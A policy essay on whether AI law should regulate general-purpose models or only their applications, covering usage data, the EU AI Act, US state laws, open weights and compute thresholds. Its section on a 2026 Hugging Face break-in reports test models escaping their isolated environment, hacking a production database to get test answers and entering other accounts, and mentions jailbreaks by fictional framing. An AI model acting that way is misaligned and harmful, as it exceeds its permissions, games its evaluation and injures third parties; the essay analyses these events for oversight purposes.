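The topics would have surprised few people in 2022, but their shares were harder to predict, and several doubled or halved within a year. Total use grew almost sixfold over the same period, so the number of messages about work more than tripled even though their share fell by 20 percentage points.

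The share of work messages fell mainly because existing users changed what they used ChatGPT for, and less because new users behaved differently. Chatterji and colleagues also found that people who had signed up at the same time sent more messages as the months went by. They attribute this partly to better models and partly to users "slowly discovering new uses for existing capabilities". If they are right, a model's uses will keep changing even without updates from its developer, and an assessment made in the week of release will become outdated.

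Outside estimates of what people do with chatbots can be far off. A 2025 ranking compiled from online posts and articles put therapy and companionship first, but in the ChatGPT sample, 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. At the volume of June 2025, that was still about 50 million messages a day, so the percentage alone would mislead a regulator worried about companionship.

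How people use one company's model is also a poor guide to how they use another's. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, compared with a third of work-related conversations with Claude in an earlier study that Chatterji and colleagues cite. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on Claude's use, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations accounted for 17% of conversations, documents and reports for 15%, and personal guidance and similar advice for 11%. In an earlier edition, with data from November 2025, the ten most common tasks made up nearly a quarter of consumer conversations, so a developer who planned only for those tasks would have missed about three quarters of those conversations.

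The recorded surprises have been more about how much people entrust to a model than about new kinds of use. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) described in August, outside research groups used roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude to study their own questions. A Stanford group found that people handed Claude consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo, in over half of the conversations, although earlier research had suggested that people keep such tasks for themselves. They did this most often when they wanted professional guidance on legal or financial questions. In nearly three quarters of conversations, people still set the direction, and they usually adapted what Claude wrote. The label "consequential" therefore covers a lot of supervised drafting as well as decisions that people actually handed over.

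### What the usage records leave out

Chatterji and colleagues excluded users under 18, people who had opted out of sharing their data, business and education accounts, deleted conversations and banned accounts. They had good reasons, mostly privacy. But people who misuse a model are likely to be overrepresented among banned accounts, and schoolchildren are one of the groups that lawmakers worry about most. Birch's hiring tool would also be missing, because it uses the model through an API rather than ChatGPT. If Alder publishes the model's weights, it will have no records from people who run the model on their own machines.

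The sorting of conversations is another weak point. In Anthropic's pilot, a researcher wrote a question, Claude answered it for each conversation, and the researcher saw only the totals. A badly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories, and such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the originals. The outside groups first tested their questions on public conversations, but some that worked there failed on real Claude traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. Anthropic also altered or removed a few categories that described how users had got around its safeguards. That is sensible, but it leaves regulators with little published data on the methods they would most like to understand.

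Even perfect records would show only how common each use is, not how important it is. In November 2026 Anthropic published a study of 207,049 research sessions, in which data analysis was the most common activity, at 33.7% of sessions with Claude. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, the scientists Anthropic surveyed rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. The gap between frequency and importance is greater for safety, since one successful request for help with a pathogen would matter more than a million requests for recipes.

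### Adding to a finished model

Suppose Alder has measured everything its model can do on the day of release. Other companies can still extend those abilities, often without changing the model's parameters. They can write better instructions, connect the model to tools such as a search engine or a calculator, or put it inside agent software, which runs the model in a loop, carries out the actions it proposes and feeds the results back to it. They can also *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

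Agent software can greatly increase how often a model completes the ten-step task. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 35% of the time. If software detects every failed step and lets the model retry it once, and the retry also succeeds 90% of the time, accuracy per step rises to 99%. The same model, with the same parameters, then completes 90% of tasks. Real software will miss some failures, and a model that has misunderstood a step may well misunderstand it again. But even if the software detected only half of the failures, the model would complete about 57% of tasks.

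How much an addition helps can depend on the model's size, which makes the gain hard to forecast. Wei and colleagues compiled several measurements of this:

- **Chain-of-thought prompting** asks a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. On mathematical word problems, it beat ordinary prompting only for models trained with about 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 100 billion parameters.
- **A scratchpad** is a similar idea, in which developers fine-tune the model to write down intermediate results. On eight-digit addition, it helped models with as few as 40 million parameters.
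- **Instruction tuning** is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions. It made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and improved a model of 68 billion. Another team soon got the method to work on smaller models with a different design.

A developer who had tried instruction tuning on a small model would have dropped it because it made the model perform worse. A company could make a similar mistake with a dangerous addition if it tested the addition on this year's model, found no effect and assumed that next year's model would be safe with it too.

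The surrounding product also changes how people use a model. Anthropic compared ordinary Claude conversations with sessions in Claude Code, its agent software for programming, and rated how much each user left to Claude's judgement on a scale from 1 to 5. When both ran on the same model, Sonnet, the rating was 0.26 points higher in Claude Code. For blog posts, the median ordinary conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. These figures measure delegation, not skill, and people who choose Claude Code may already be more willing to delegate. Still, they suggest that Alder can't infer the amount of human supervision from the model alone.

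Fine-tuning a model for a narrow purpose doesn't necessarily remove its other abilities. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Ganguli and colleagues report that players could, with the right inputs, get the game to discuss any topic, which gave them general access to GPT-3. Since light fine-tuning does not normally make anyone the provider of a new model, the original provider remains responsible for the model, even though it may never have seen the modification.

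### What can be foreseen

Some uses are easy to foresee because people wanted them long before language models existed. Ganguli and colleagues tested whether language models could predict which defendants would reoffend. They thought nobody should use language models for this, and chose it partly because nobody yet seemed to be doing so. But American courts already had software for the purpose, so a legislator could have guessed that someone would eventually try a language model. Similarly, the EU put law enforcement, hiring and credit on its list of sensitive uses in 2021 because decisions in those areas can do serious harm, and it did not have to forecast any model's abilities.

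Broad classes of misuse are foreseeable because fraud, propaganda, hacking and weapon-making are all older than AI, and a model that can write, program and explain science will attract people who want help with them. A provider can't plausibly claim that it never imagined an attempt, but it may be unable to predict which model will first be good enough to make a difference, or through which product. The AI Act's recitals listed offensive hacking and loss of human control as systemic risks two years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but reading them would not have led Hugging Face to expect an intrusion from another company's test.

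A law can reasonably require Alder to test its finished model for these classes of misuse, including with the tools and agent software that a determined user would add. The Council's 2022 text would have required something close to a full list of uses, which is unreasonable because information about specific uses comes later, and mostly to others. Birch knows that it sells a hiring tool, and the supermarket knows whom it has rejected, so rules about hiring can place duties on them that Alder could not fulfil.

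The assessment of the model also needs a date. New agent software can change the risk without changing the model's parameters, by letting an old model complete tasks that it used to fail, and a duty to reassess only after retraining would miss this. If the model is behind an API, Alder can repeat its tests, watch for misuse and restrict access if it finds a problem. Once it has published the weights, it can still repeat the tests but has no dependable way to watch for misuse or restrict access. Its assessment before release therefore has to include a margin for additions that nobody has invented yet, and that margin will be partly guesswork.

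## Regulating the model or only its applications

Since Alder can't know most of what people will do with its model, a legislator might leave it alone and regulate Birch and the supermarket, who do know. Or the legislator might make Alder deal with the hazards that exist whatever the use. The argument for placing duties on the model has four premises:

1. Some hazards arise in the model and pass into every product built on it.
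2. Only the developer can test for these hazards and fix them cheaply.
3. Rules on applications miss malicious users, and they miss what a developer does with its own model.
4. Few developers would have to comply.

Most people who want rules only on applications accept that AI can do serious harm. They disagree with those who want to regulate the model about where the harm arises and who can best prevent it.

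### Premise 1: hazards travel with the model

Suppose again that Alder's model can plan an attack on a hospital's network, and that users can get past its refusals by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. Birch's hiring tool and another company's homework helper may then have the same weakness, since both send their users' text to Alder's model. Similarly, when the inflators in Takata's airbags began to explode, more than a dozen car makers had to recall cars because they had all bought the same part.

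Unlike an inflator, which does the same job in every car, a language model can be more or less dangerous depending on how it is deployed. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the settings in which a developer may run a single model. Customers get a version that refuses harmful requests, has limited permissions and runs behind content filters. The developer's own staff may get a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, and they may let it change code or start training runs. If the risk differs this much between two uses of one model, testing the model alone doesn't measure the risk of either use.

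The objection is correct about risk, but a model-level rule depends on a narrower premise. An attack on the hospital requires both a model that can plan it and a setting that lets the model try. Birch can restrict the setting, for instance by accepting only CVs, but it can't remove the ability from the model's parameters. The premise therefore holds best where the ability is hard to obtain, as with sophisticated hacking, and less well for unfair hiring. A bias may come from Alder's training data, but how much harm it does depends on what Birch asks the model to score and whether a recruiter checks the result.

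### Premise 2: the developer can do it cheaply

Suppose, using invented figures, that a thorough set of tests for dangerous abilities costs €2 million and that 300 companies build products on Alder's model. If each company ran the tests, the total cost would be €600 million. If Alder ran them once and each company spent €50,000 checking what its own product adds, the total would be €17 million.

The saving depends on whether Alder's results still hold inside the other companies' products. If Birch connects the model to agent software that lets it complete tasks it used to fail, Birch may have to start again, and much of the saving disappears. The size of the saving therefore has to be measured, and it will differ between a hiring form and an autonomous programming agent.

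Alder's advantage over Birch is greater in repairing the model than in testing it. A company that uses the model through an API can filter its inputs and outputs, but usually only Alder can retrain the original. Outsiders also struggle to find out why a model misbehaved. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the independent evaluator METR said investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Birch can't do any of this for Alder's model.

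Alder, however, has a commercial reason not to find problems, and it doesn't know Birch's users. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, finds "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. Problems are also sometimes much easier to fix in the application than in the model. Birch can reject every input that isn't a CV with almost no effort, whereas Alder has to stop its model from helping people who attack networks while keeping it useful to people who defend them.

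Alder's conflict of interest is a reason for someone else to check its tests, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend outside evaluations and protection for whistleblowers. But it doesn't justify handing the tests to companies that lack the access to run them. The objection based on an inexpensive filter, such as one that accepts only CVs, is better, but such a filter works only for narrow products. General chatbots and programming agents have no equivalent.

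### Premise 3: users with no declared purpose

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems depend on a declared purpose, and a person who uses a general chatbot to write messages defrauding pensioners won't declare that purpose or keep logs for a regulator. Criminal law applies to the fraud, but the product rules do little to constrain the person committing it. The company that runs the chatbot may be the only party that can see the requests and has a reason to obey the law.

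Developers also use their own models, often before anyone else does. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. A developer may never sell a model but still use it to write code, handle personnel work, analyse users' behaviour or help design the next model. Kwon and Casper point out that a product on sale generates user complaints, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors, which can alert a regulator. Regulators don't get these warnings about a model used only inside the company.

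Defenders of application-only rules can answer that companies have always used powerful tools on their own premises. They can argue that a company may have to pay damages if its tool injures an outsider, but that the state should not inspect a tool that injures nobody. An incident in July 2026 tested this argument.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI (2026), the company was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which it never meant to release, could attack computer systems. To find the upper limit of their abilities, OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and left out the filters that customers face. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production database to obtain the answers to the test. They also got into four accounts on other services.

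Hugging Face detected the activity and stopped it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, describes a hack that the agents coordinated among themselves over several days. Anthropic has had the same problem as OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that, by Anthropic's account, its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing.

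Rules on applications, including the draft rule on general chatbots, would not have applied to any of this, because the exercise was a test in OpenAI's own research environment and involved no customer.

The answer about damages is a little stronger, since Hugging Face could ask a court to find that OpenAI had been careless. But a victim first needs to know whom to sue. The programmer Simon Willison records that when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it didn't yet know which model was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models five days later, but a less forthcoming company, or one with worse logs, might not have done so. Criminal law also fits poorly, because the American computer-crime statute mainly punishes people who get into a computer on purpose, and OpenAI's account gives no sign that anyone there intended the break-in.

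The incident supports the premise that application rules miss internal use, but it gives much less support to the idea that existing model-level rules would have prevented the harm. OpenAI already had duties under Article 55, although the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August. Article 55 also requires companies to test their most advanced models for dangerous behaviour, and this harm arose from such a test. Its security duty is mainly about protecting the model from intruders, not preventing intrusions by the model, which is what happened here. A regulator would have to rely on the broader duty to reduce risks from a model's development, and read it as requiring companies to contain their experiments.

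### Models that nobody sells

It is also uncertain whether the AI Act applies to a model that never leaves the company. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's later technical report, which attributes the "broadest confirmed role" in the break-in to an internal-only research model. The duties for released models are easier to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released, but the research model's legal position is much harder to work out.

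Under Article 2, the Act applies to providers who place a general-purpose model on the EU market and to providers who sell an AI system or put it into service. Putting into service includes supplying a system for one's "own use in the Union". Kwon and Casper combine this with Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A company that equips its model with tools and deploys it for its own staff has arguably done both, so the Act's duties for models would apply.

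There are several objections to this reading:

- Recital 97 also says that the model duties should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.
- The definition of a general-purpose model, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) notes, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.
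- The Act exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.
- A company that runs its model only in California may not be using it "in the Union", although the Act can also apply where people in the EU use a system's output.

Pistillo, who works at the evaluation company Apollo Research, calls the question open. He proposes that the Act covers internal use unless the sole purpose is scientific research, and that it excludes testing before internal use begins. The Act would then cover a model that helps staff write commercial software, but might well not cover a prototype that the company was only evaluating. Even this fairly broad reading could therefore exclude the model that played the largest part in the break-in.

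The uncertainty affects the duty to report. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but that companies might not have to report future ones. OpenAI did inform the AI Office. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a blog post, but both can be true if the post came first.

Even if the Act covers a model in internal use, the AI Office will learn less about it than about a model on the market. Companies that have signed the code of practice write a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results when they place it on the market. For a model used only internally, Kwon and Casper find that regulators would mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents. The AI Office can ask for more, but it first has to know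 that it has a reason to ask.

California's frontier-model law, SB 53, explicitly covers developers' internal use of their own models, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has nearly identical provisions. Large developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must send the state a confidential summary of these assessments every quarter. They must also review the assessments before releasing a model or using it "extensively" inside the company, a term neither law defines.

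Kwon and Casper describe how a company could comply and still leave the regulator with outdated information. The company assesses a model in January, then retrains it a little every day in February and connects it to more of the company's software. By March the model can do far more, but each change was too small to disclose under the company's own criteria. When the quarterly summary arrives, the state cannot check it independently.

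Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. But in California a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A break-in that hurt nobody would count only under a separate category, which requires that the model deceive its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

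The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would oblige developers of advanced AI to hand over code, data and weights on request, but its ban on non-compliant releases would apply only once a system left the developer's custody. A developer could therefore ignore the bill's requirements for years as long as it kept the system to itself. New York requires large developers to register, so the state at least knows whom to ask, though not what models they run.

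If the purpose of regulating models is to cover their internal use, the duties have to begin before a model is sold. A law on models that applies only once they reach the market would not cover internal use before then, which is the same criticism made of rules that regulate only applications.

### Premise 4: few developers

The software company Secure Privacy estimates that roughly 5 to 15 providers worldwide are above the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. This is a vendor's estimate and doesn't list the providers, so it is useful only as an order of magnitude. Even 30 providers would be far fewer than the companies that build products on these models, and few enough to supervise. Fortune reports that the AI Office is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, which is a substantial team for a dozen providers but far too small to cover every company that sells a chatbot.

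With a fixed threshold, the number of regulated companies will grow as computing gets cheaper and more developers can afford a training run of any given size. The threshold will gradually cover companies that lawmakers never had in mind. Costs can also spread beyond the companies with legal duties, because Alder can raise its prices to cover its own costs or demand assurances from Birch by contract. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, worries mainly about the effect on small developers.

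Lawmakers can raise the threshold so that only a few developers have to comply. Bommasani and colleagues advise them to provide for this in advance, including for replacing the measurement itself. If a legislature neglects these updates, the law will come to cover more developers than it intended. The case for model duties could survive if many developers had to comply, but lawmakers would have to show that the hazards justified a much higher total cost of compliance.

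### Safety depends on the setting

The case for regulating only applications starts from the claim that nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing how, where and by whom it will be used. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. Their best-known example is a phishing email, which tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text may be an ordinary message from a personnel department. The harm lies in the link and the sender's intentions, neither of which is available to the model. A model that refused every request for such text would be useless for office work. Email providers can scan the link and companies can train their staff, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on those defences.

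*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the same two authors for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a related point about accuracy. An American software company had sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but badly in hospitals, where it missed about two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. More testing by the developer could not have replaced observing the tool in use on a ward.

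Both examples are convincing, and both involve outputs whose value or harm comes mostly from the setting. A workable recipe for a pathogen, by contrast, is dangerous in most settings and in the hands of almost anyone who wants to use it. A model can also detect a request for such a recipe more easily than it can detect a phishing email. The argument therefore shows that a model-level label can't certify a product as safe, but some abilities may still be dangerous enough to warrant attention at the level of the model.

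The setting mattered a great deal in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards and the isolation failed. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call it a failure of containment. But the setting was the developer's own, so a regulator who took context seriously would still have had to regulate OpenAI.

### Laws that already exist

Supporters of regulating only applications also argue that harmful uses are mostly illegal already. An employer who discriminates breaks the same law whether a model or a manager ranked the applicants. Medical software needs approval as a medical device, and a bank must justify its lending decisions to a financial supervisor. These authorities also know their fields, so a hospital inspector is more likely than the AI Office to notice that a summary has left out a patient's allergy.

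*The California Report* supports this, even though it concentrates on frontier models. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harms that occur after release, and they expect existing authorities to be able to deal with some of these harms without new AI powers, though a review of those authorities may reveal gaps. Such gaps weaken the argument. A hospital regulator can require a hospital to keep backups, but it has no power over the company whose test went wrong in another country, and a bank regulator can't ask why several banks' assistants all failed in the same way on the same morning.

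The remaining complaint is about the cost of compliance. A university group that publishes a general model for research can't say what it is for, so a duty to assess every risk would be open-ended, and the safest response would be not to publish. This was a good argument against Parliament's June 2023 text, which had no threshold. It is weaker against rules limited to models that cost tens of millions of euros or more to train, because hardly any university group can afford one. Companies that train such models and give away the weights still have reason to complain.

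### November 2023

These arguments nearly decided the AI Act. In the autumn of 2023, negotiators from Parliament and the Council had made progress on a scheme with stricter duties for more powerful models. But Spain, which then chaired the Council, met resistance from France, Germany and Italy, three of the largest member states. On 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, the three countries circulated a paper in which they asked for a code of conduct in place of rules in the Act.

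The paper said that risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", as quoted by TechInformed. The three governments also argued, according to The Decoder, that general rules on models would conflict with the Act's risk-based and technology-neutral approach. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation", without sanctions at first. Developers would publish model cards, short documents that describe what a model can do and where it fails, and a governance body would help write the guidelines.

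The governments also had industrial reasons. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, attributes the paper to pressure from Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha, which were both developing such models. An earlier plan would have applied the code only to the biggest providers, most of them American. The three governments feared that customers would then trust smaller European providers less, so they wanted the code to cover companies of every size (Baker McKenzie, 2023).

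That makes the paper an unusual example of the application-only view, because a model card is a duty on the model's developer and makes sense only if some facts about the model matter to everyone who builds on it. The proposal would also have covered more developers than the top tier that lawmakers eventually adopted. The three governments accepted duties on developers but opposed making them legally binding. Verfassungsblog's main criticism was that nobody outside the companies would check whether they kept their promises, and nothing would happen if they didn't.

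The AI Now Institute, an American research group, had argued the opposite in April in a brief called *General Purpose AI Poses Serious Risks, Should Not Be Excluded From the EU's AI Act*. It said that risks built in during development carry over to the products that use these models, and that developers should not be able to escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer. On 28 November a group of AI experts also wrote to the German government to warn against dropping the models from the Act.

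The European Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but, according to Taylor Wessing (2023), weakened the regulation overall. The December agreement included concessions to both camps. Companies help shape a code of practice and may decline to sign it, but they still have binding duties, and a company that rejects the code must show the AI Office that it complies in some other way.

### Resilience

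Narayanan and Kapoor have since broadened the application-only argument. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation, STABL, and explain the view behind it. They regard AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the models' abilities will. They also think society needs many kinds of defence besides alignment, the attempt to make models behave as intended, and they call resilience the most neglected.

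For the hospital, resilience would mean patched software, tested backups and staff who can work on paper for a week. These measures help whether the attack comes from Alder's model, a foreign model that no Western regulator has examined, or a teenager. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, a defence that depends on denying people access to dangerous abilities will eventually fail.

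Their position supports the older case for regulating only applications less than it appears to. They criticise people who treat existing professions, procedures and regulators as fixed and expect the technology to adapt to them, and they want serious reform of these institutions. Someone who says that sector law already covers harmful uses is close to the attitude they reject.

Resilience also doesn't make model duties redundant. Thousands of hospitals would need years to improve their defences, while a dozen developers can test their next models before release. Even if Alder's safeguards only delay the spread of an ability by a year, hospitals can use that year to prepare. The benefit depends on whether they do, and Kapoor and colleagues reasonably want this measured.

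### Weights that anyone can download

Models with published weights pose problems for both positions. The problem for supporters of model duties is that Alder loses control of the model once people download it. Users can remove the model's refusals with a modest amount of further training, and a recall by the AI Office would remove the file from the official page but not the copies already downloaded.

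The duties therefore have to take nearly all their effect before publication. If testing reveals a dangerous ability that Alder can't remove, the only effective measure left is not to publish. For open weights, a duty to assess and reduce risk can become a ban on publication.

Regulating only applications has a different problem, which is that the rules don't reach someone who downloads Alder's model and runs it at home to attack a hospital. There is no seller like Birch to regulate, no declared purpose and no log, and the police will be the first officials to hear of the attack. Downstream defences such as backups still work, but rules on AI applications don't contribute to them.

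Open weights also help the victims of attacks. OpenAI acknowledges that Hugging Face had already begun to contain the attack and reconstruct it with its own open-source models when the two companies made contact. Willison considers the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software less secure. OpenAI has a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its models' hacking capabilities, but Hugging Face joined it only after the break-in. Such programmes tend to reach organisations that expect an attack, which leaves out many victims.

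The incident shows that a defender benefits from a capable model under its own control, but not that everyone should be able to download the most capable one. Attackers can use it too, and hospitals install patches more slowly than criminals try exploits. The useful measure is what researchers call *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds compared with what people can already get. If an equally capable model has been available for a year, stopping Alder from publishing achieves little. If Alder would be the first to publish a model that can break into well-defended networks, the decision matters a great deal, and Alder can't reverse it.

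A model-level rule for open weights is therefore important but should be narrow. It should apply mainly to the first models that pass a dangerous level of ability and place few requirements on later ones. A fixed threshold can't do this by itself, because it treats all models above it the same, regardless of which came first.

### Duties at both levels

Most of these arguments are compatible. Alder's tests can't certify Birch's hiring tool, and careful hiring at Birch does nothing about a break-out at Alder's laboratory. The AI Act already imposes duties at both levels, so the practical question is whether each duty does something the others don't.

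| Hazard | What Alder can do | What Birch or its customer can do | Risk of duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with attacks on networks | Test for the ability, train refusals, watch for misuse | Restrict what users can enter | High, if both run the same attack tests |
| Unfair ranking of applicants | Disclose known biases and the sources of the data | Test on realistic applications, let recruiters overrule | High, if both have to vouch for the same training data |
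| A break-out during an internal test | Contain the test, report the incident | Nothing | None |
| Misuse of downloaded weights | Test and decide before publishing | Nothing, if the user builds the tool alone | None |

The case for duties at both levels is clearest in the bottom half of the table, where there is nobody for application rules to bind. In the top half, duties at the two levels may duplicate each other, so a supporter of the mixed position should be able to name a harm that would go unprevented if any one duty there were removed. That would be hard for a duty on Birch to repeat Alder's attack tests on an unchanged model, but easy for a duty to test the model again after connecting it to a hospital's database.

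Birch must also be able to use Alder's results. Article 25 requires a written agreement between them, which could cover test reports, known faults and notice of changes to the model. Alder will resist handing over details that help a competitor or an attacker, but if Birch receives only a summary saying that the tests went well, it would have to repeat the work. Companies that modify a model also need to be able to use the original provider's results. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* treats the point at which a modifier becomes a provider as a central question for compliance, and a recital of the Act limits such a company's duties to the modification. A hospital group that heavily retrains Alder's model would therefore document its own additions but not have to reconstruct Alder's original training.

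Duplication is most likely inside a single company. If Alder sells a chatbot built on its own model, the duties for models apply in addition to those for systems (Recital 97). Under the Commission's draft guidelines the chatbot may also be high-risk, so Alder could owe two risk assessments, two sets of technical documents and two kinds of incident report for what its engineers regard as one product. But the Act gives the AI Office powers over both the model and the system in this case, so the office could accept one set of evidence for both. It would be well placed to do so because, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it prefers to hold technical discussions before using its formal powers.

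Nobody can yet measure how much duplication the Act causes, because the duties for listed high-risk uses don't begin until December 2027. The first good evidence will be in the file that Birch compiles for its hiring tool. The division of labour works if Birch can attach Alder's test results and focus on recruiters and applicants, but not if half the file consists of Birch's guesses about how Alder trained its model.

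## How training compute is counted and where laws draw the line

A law that puts special duties on a few models has to identify them, ideally before their developers finish training them. The EU and American states use training compute to do this. The figure is less objective than it looks because it depends on which computation lawmakers decide to count, and their decision can move a model across the threshold.

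### Six operations per parameter

The formula C ≈ 6 × P × D estimates training compute (C) from a model's parameters (P, often written N) and training tokens (D). The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the *forward pass*, which produces a prediction, the computer uses two operations per parameter, multiplying a signal by the parameter and adding the result to a running total. A finished model runs only this pass when people use it. In training, the computer then compares the prediction with the actual next token and works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change. This *backward pass* takes about four operations per parameter: two to carry the error back to the previous layer and two to calculate how much the parameter contributed to it.

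Suppose Alder trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The result is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, and it would stay below until Alder had used about 24 trillion tokens. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

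This is nearly four times the threshold. D, the number of training tokens, includes repetitions. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer trained a model on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts as about 10 trillion tokens.

The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with the ones before it, which grows with the length of the passages in training. A footnote in the Commission's guidelines lets providers ignore this work if the model has far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in a passage, a test that any modern language model passes. But the 2020 research that the Commission cites for the formula applies the test to the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, which is much smaller than the number of parameters. A model with a width of 8,192 would fail that version of the test on passages of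 128,000 tokens, and its true compute on them would be more than double the estimate. Developers usually reserve such long passages for a small part of training, so the error in the total is normally modest.

A larger error can arise with models that use only part of their parameters at a time. A *mixture of experts* contains many sub-networks, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Suppose Alder's next model has 400 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion for any one token, and Alder again trains it on 15 trillion tokens. Putting all the parameters into the formula gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold, while putting in only the active ones gives 3.6 × 10^24, less than the 70-billion-parameter model needed.

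Training compute for a mixture-of-experts model should be calculated from the parameters used for each token, rather than the total, because the computer does no arithmetic with the experts it skips. The Commission's formula uses the total number of parameters, but the Commission offers it only for some dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For other models, a provider can multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which leaves out the skipped experts.

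### Counting chips instead

A provider can also estimate compute from its hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the most operations a chip can do per second, and U the share of that maximum it achieved. In one example, the Commission assumes chips that can each do 989 trillion operations per second and achieve half of that. At that rate, 16,000 chips would take about eight weeks to do the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of the Llama model.

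U, the share of the chips' peak performance actually used, is the weak point of the estimate, since the Commission assumes 50% in its examples. If the chips really achieved 35%, the estimate would be over 40% too high. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, discusses comparing the two methods to verify what a provider declares. A provider that wanted to understate its compute would have to report chip hours that matched its false token count. The comparison doesn't help with training runs that a provider never declares. For those, the study discusses protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

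The Commission accepts any estimation method if the provider believes the result is accurate within 30%. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25 and still have made an acceptable estimate. It must make the estimate before the large first training run. If the result is below the threshold, the company must keep counting compute for as long as it develops the model, because later updates belong to the same model. A company could release a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and move it into the top tier a year later by training it further.

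### What goes into the total

Under Recital 111, total training compute includes computation for activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment. The Commission does not think a complete list of these activities is feasible. As a general rule, it wants providers to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, and it gives examples of what they may leave out.

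| Computation | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| The large first run and the provider's later training of the model | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private, including rejected samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training another model whose parameters the provider reuses | Yes |
| Training a larger model that serves only as a teacher | No |
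| Training a second model that scores the first one's answers | No |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No |
| Evaluations and adversarial testing | No |

(For the lower threshold of 10^23, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose at all, only computation that directly updates the parameters counts.)

*Synthetic data*, which is training material generated by a model, can push another model's compute total over the threshold. Suppose Alder uses a dense model with 400 billion parameters to generate 5 trillion tokens, keeps the best fifth and includes it in the 15 trillion tokens used to train its 70-billion-parameter model. Generating tokens takes only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, so it adds 2 × 400 billion × 5 trillion = 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The rejected tokens count because Alder had to generate them to select the best fifth. The total rises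 from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP and crosses the threshold.

If Alder published all 5 trillion tokens, the total would fall back to 6.3 × 10^24, even though the model would be the same. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. That reason applies well to text that Alder found on the web but poorly to text that it generated itself.

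In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many problems, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and further training makes the successful ones more likely. Under the general rule, Alder should count the compute used for both the attempts and the training that follows. It may leave out the compute used to train the second model, but the exemption does not clearly cover running that model millions of times to score answers.

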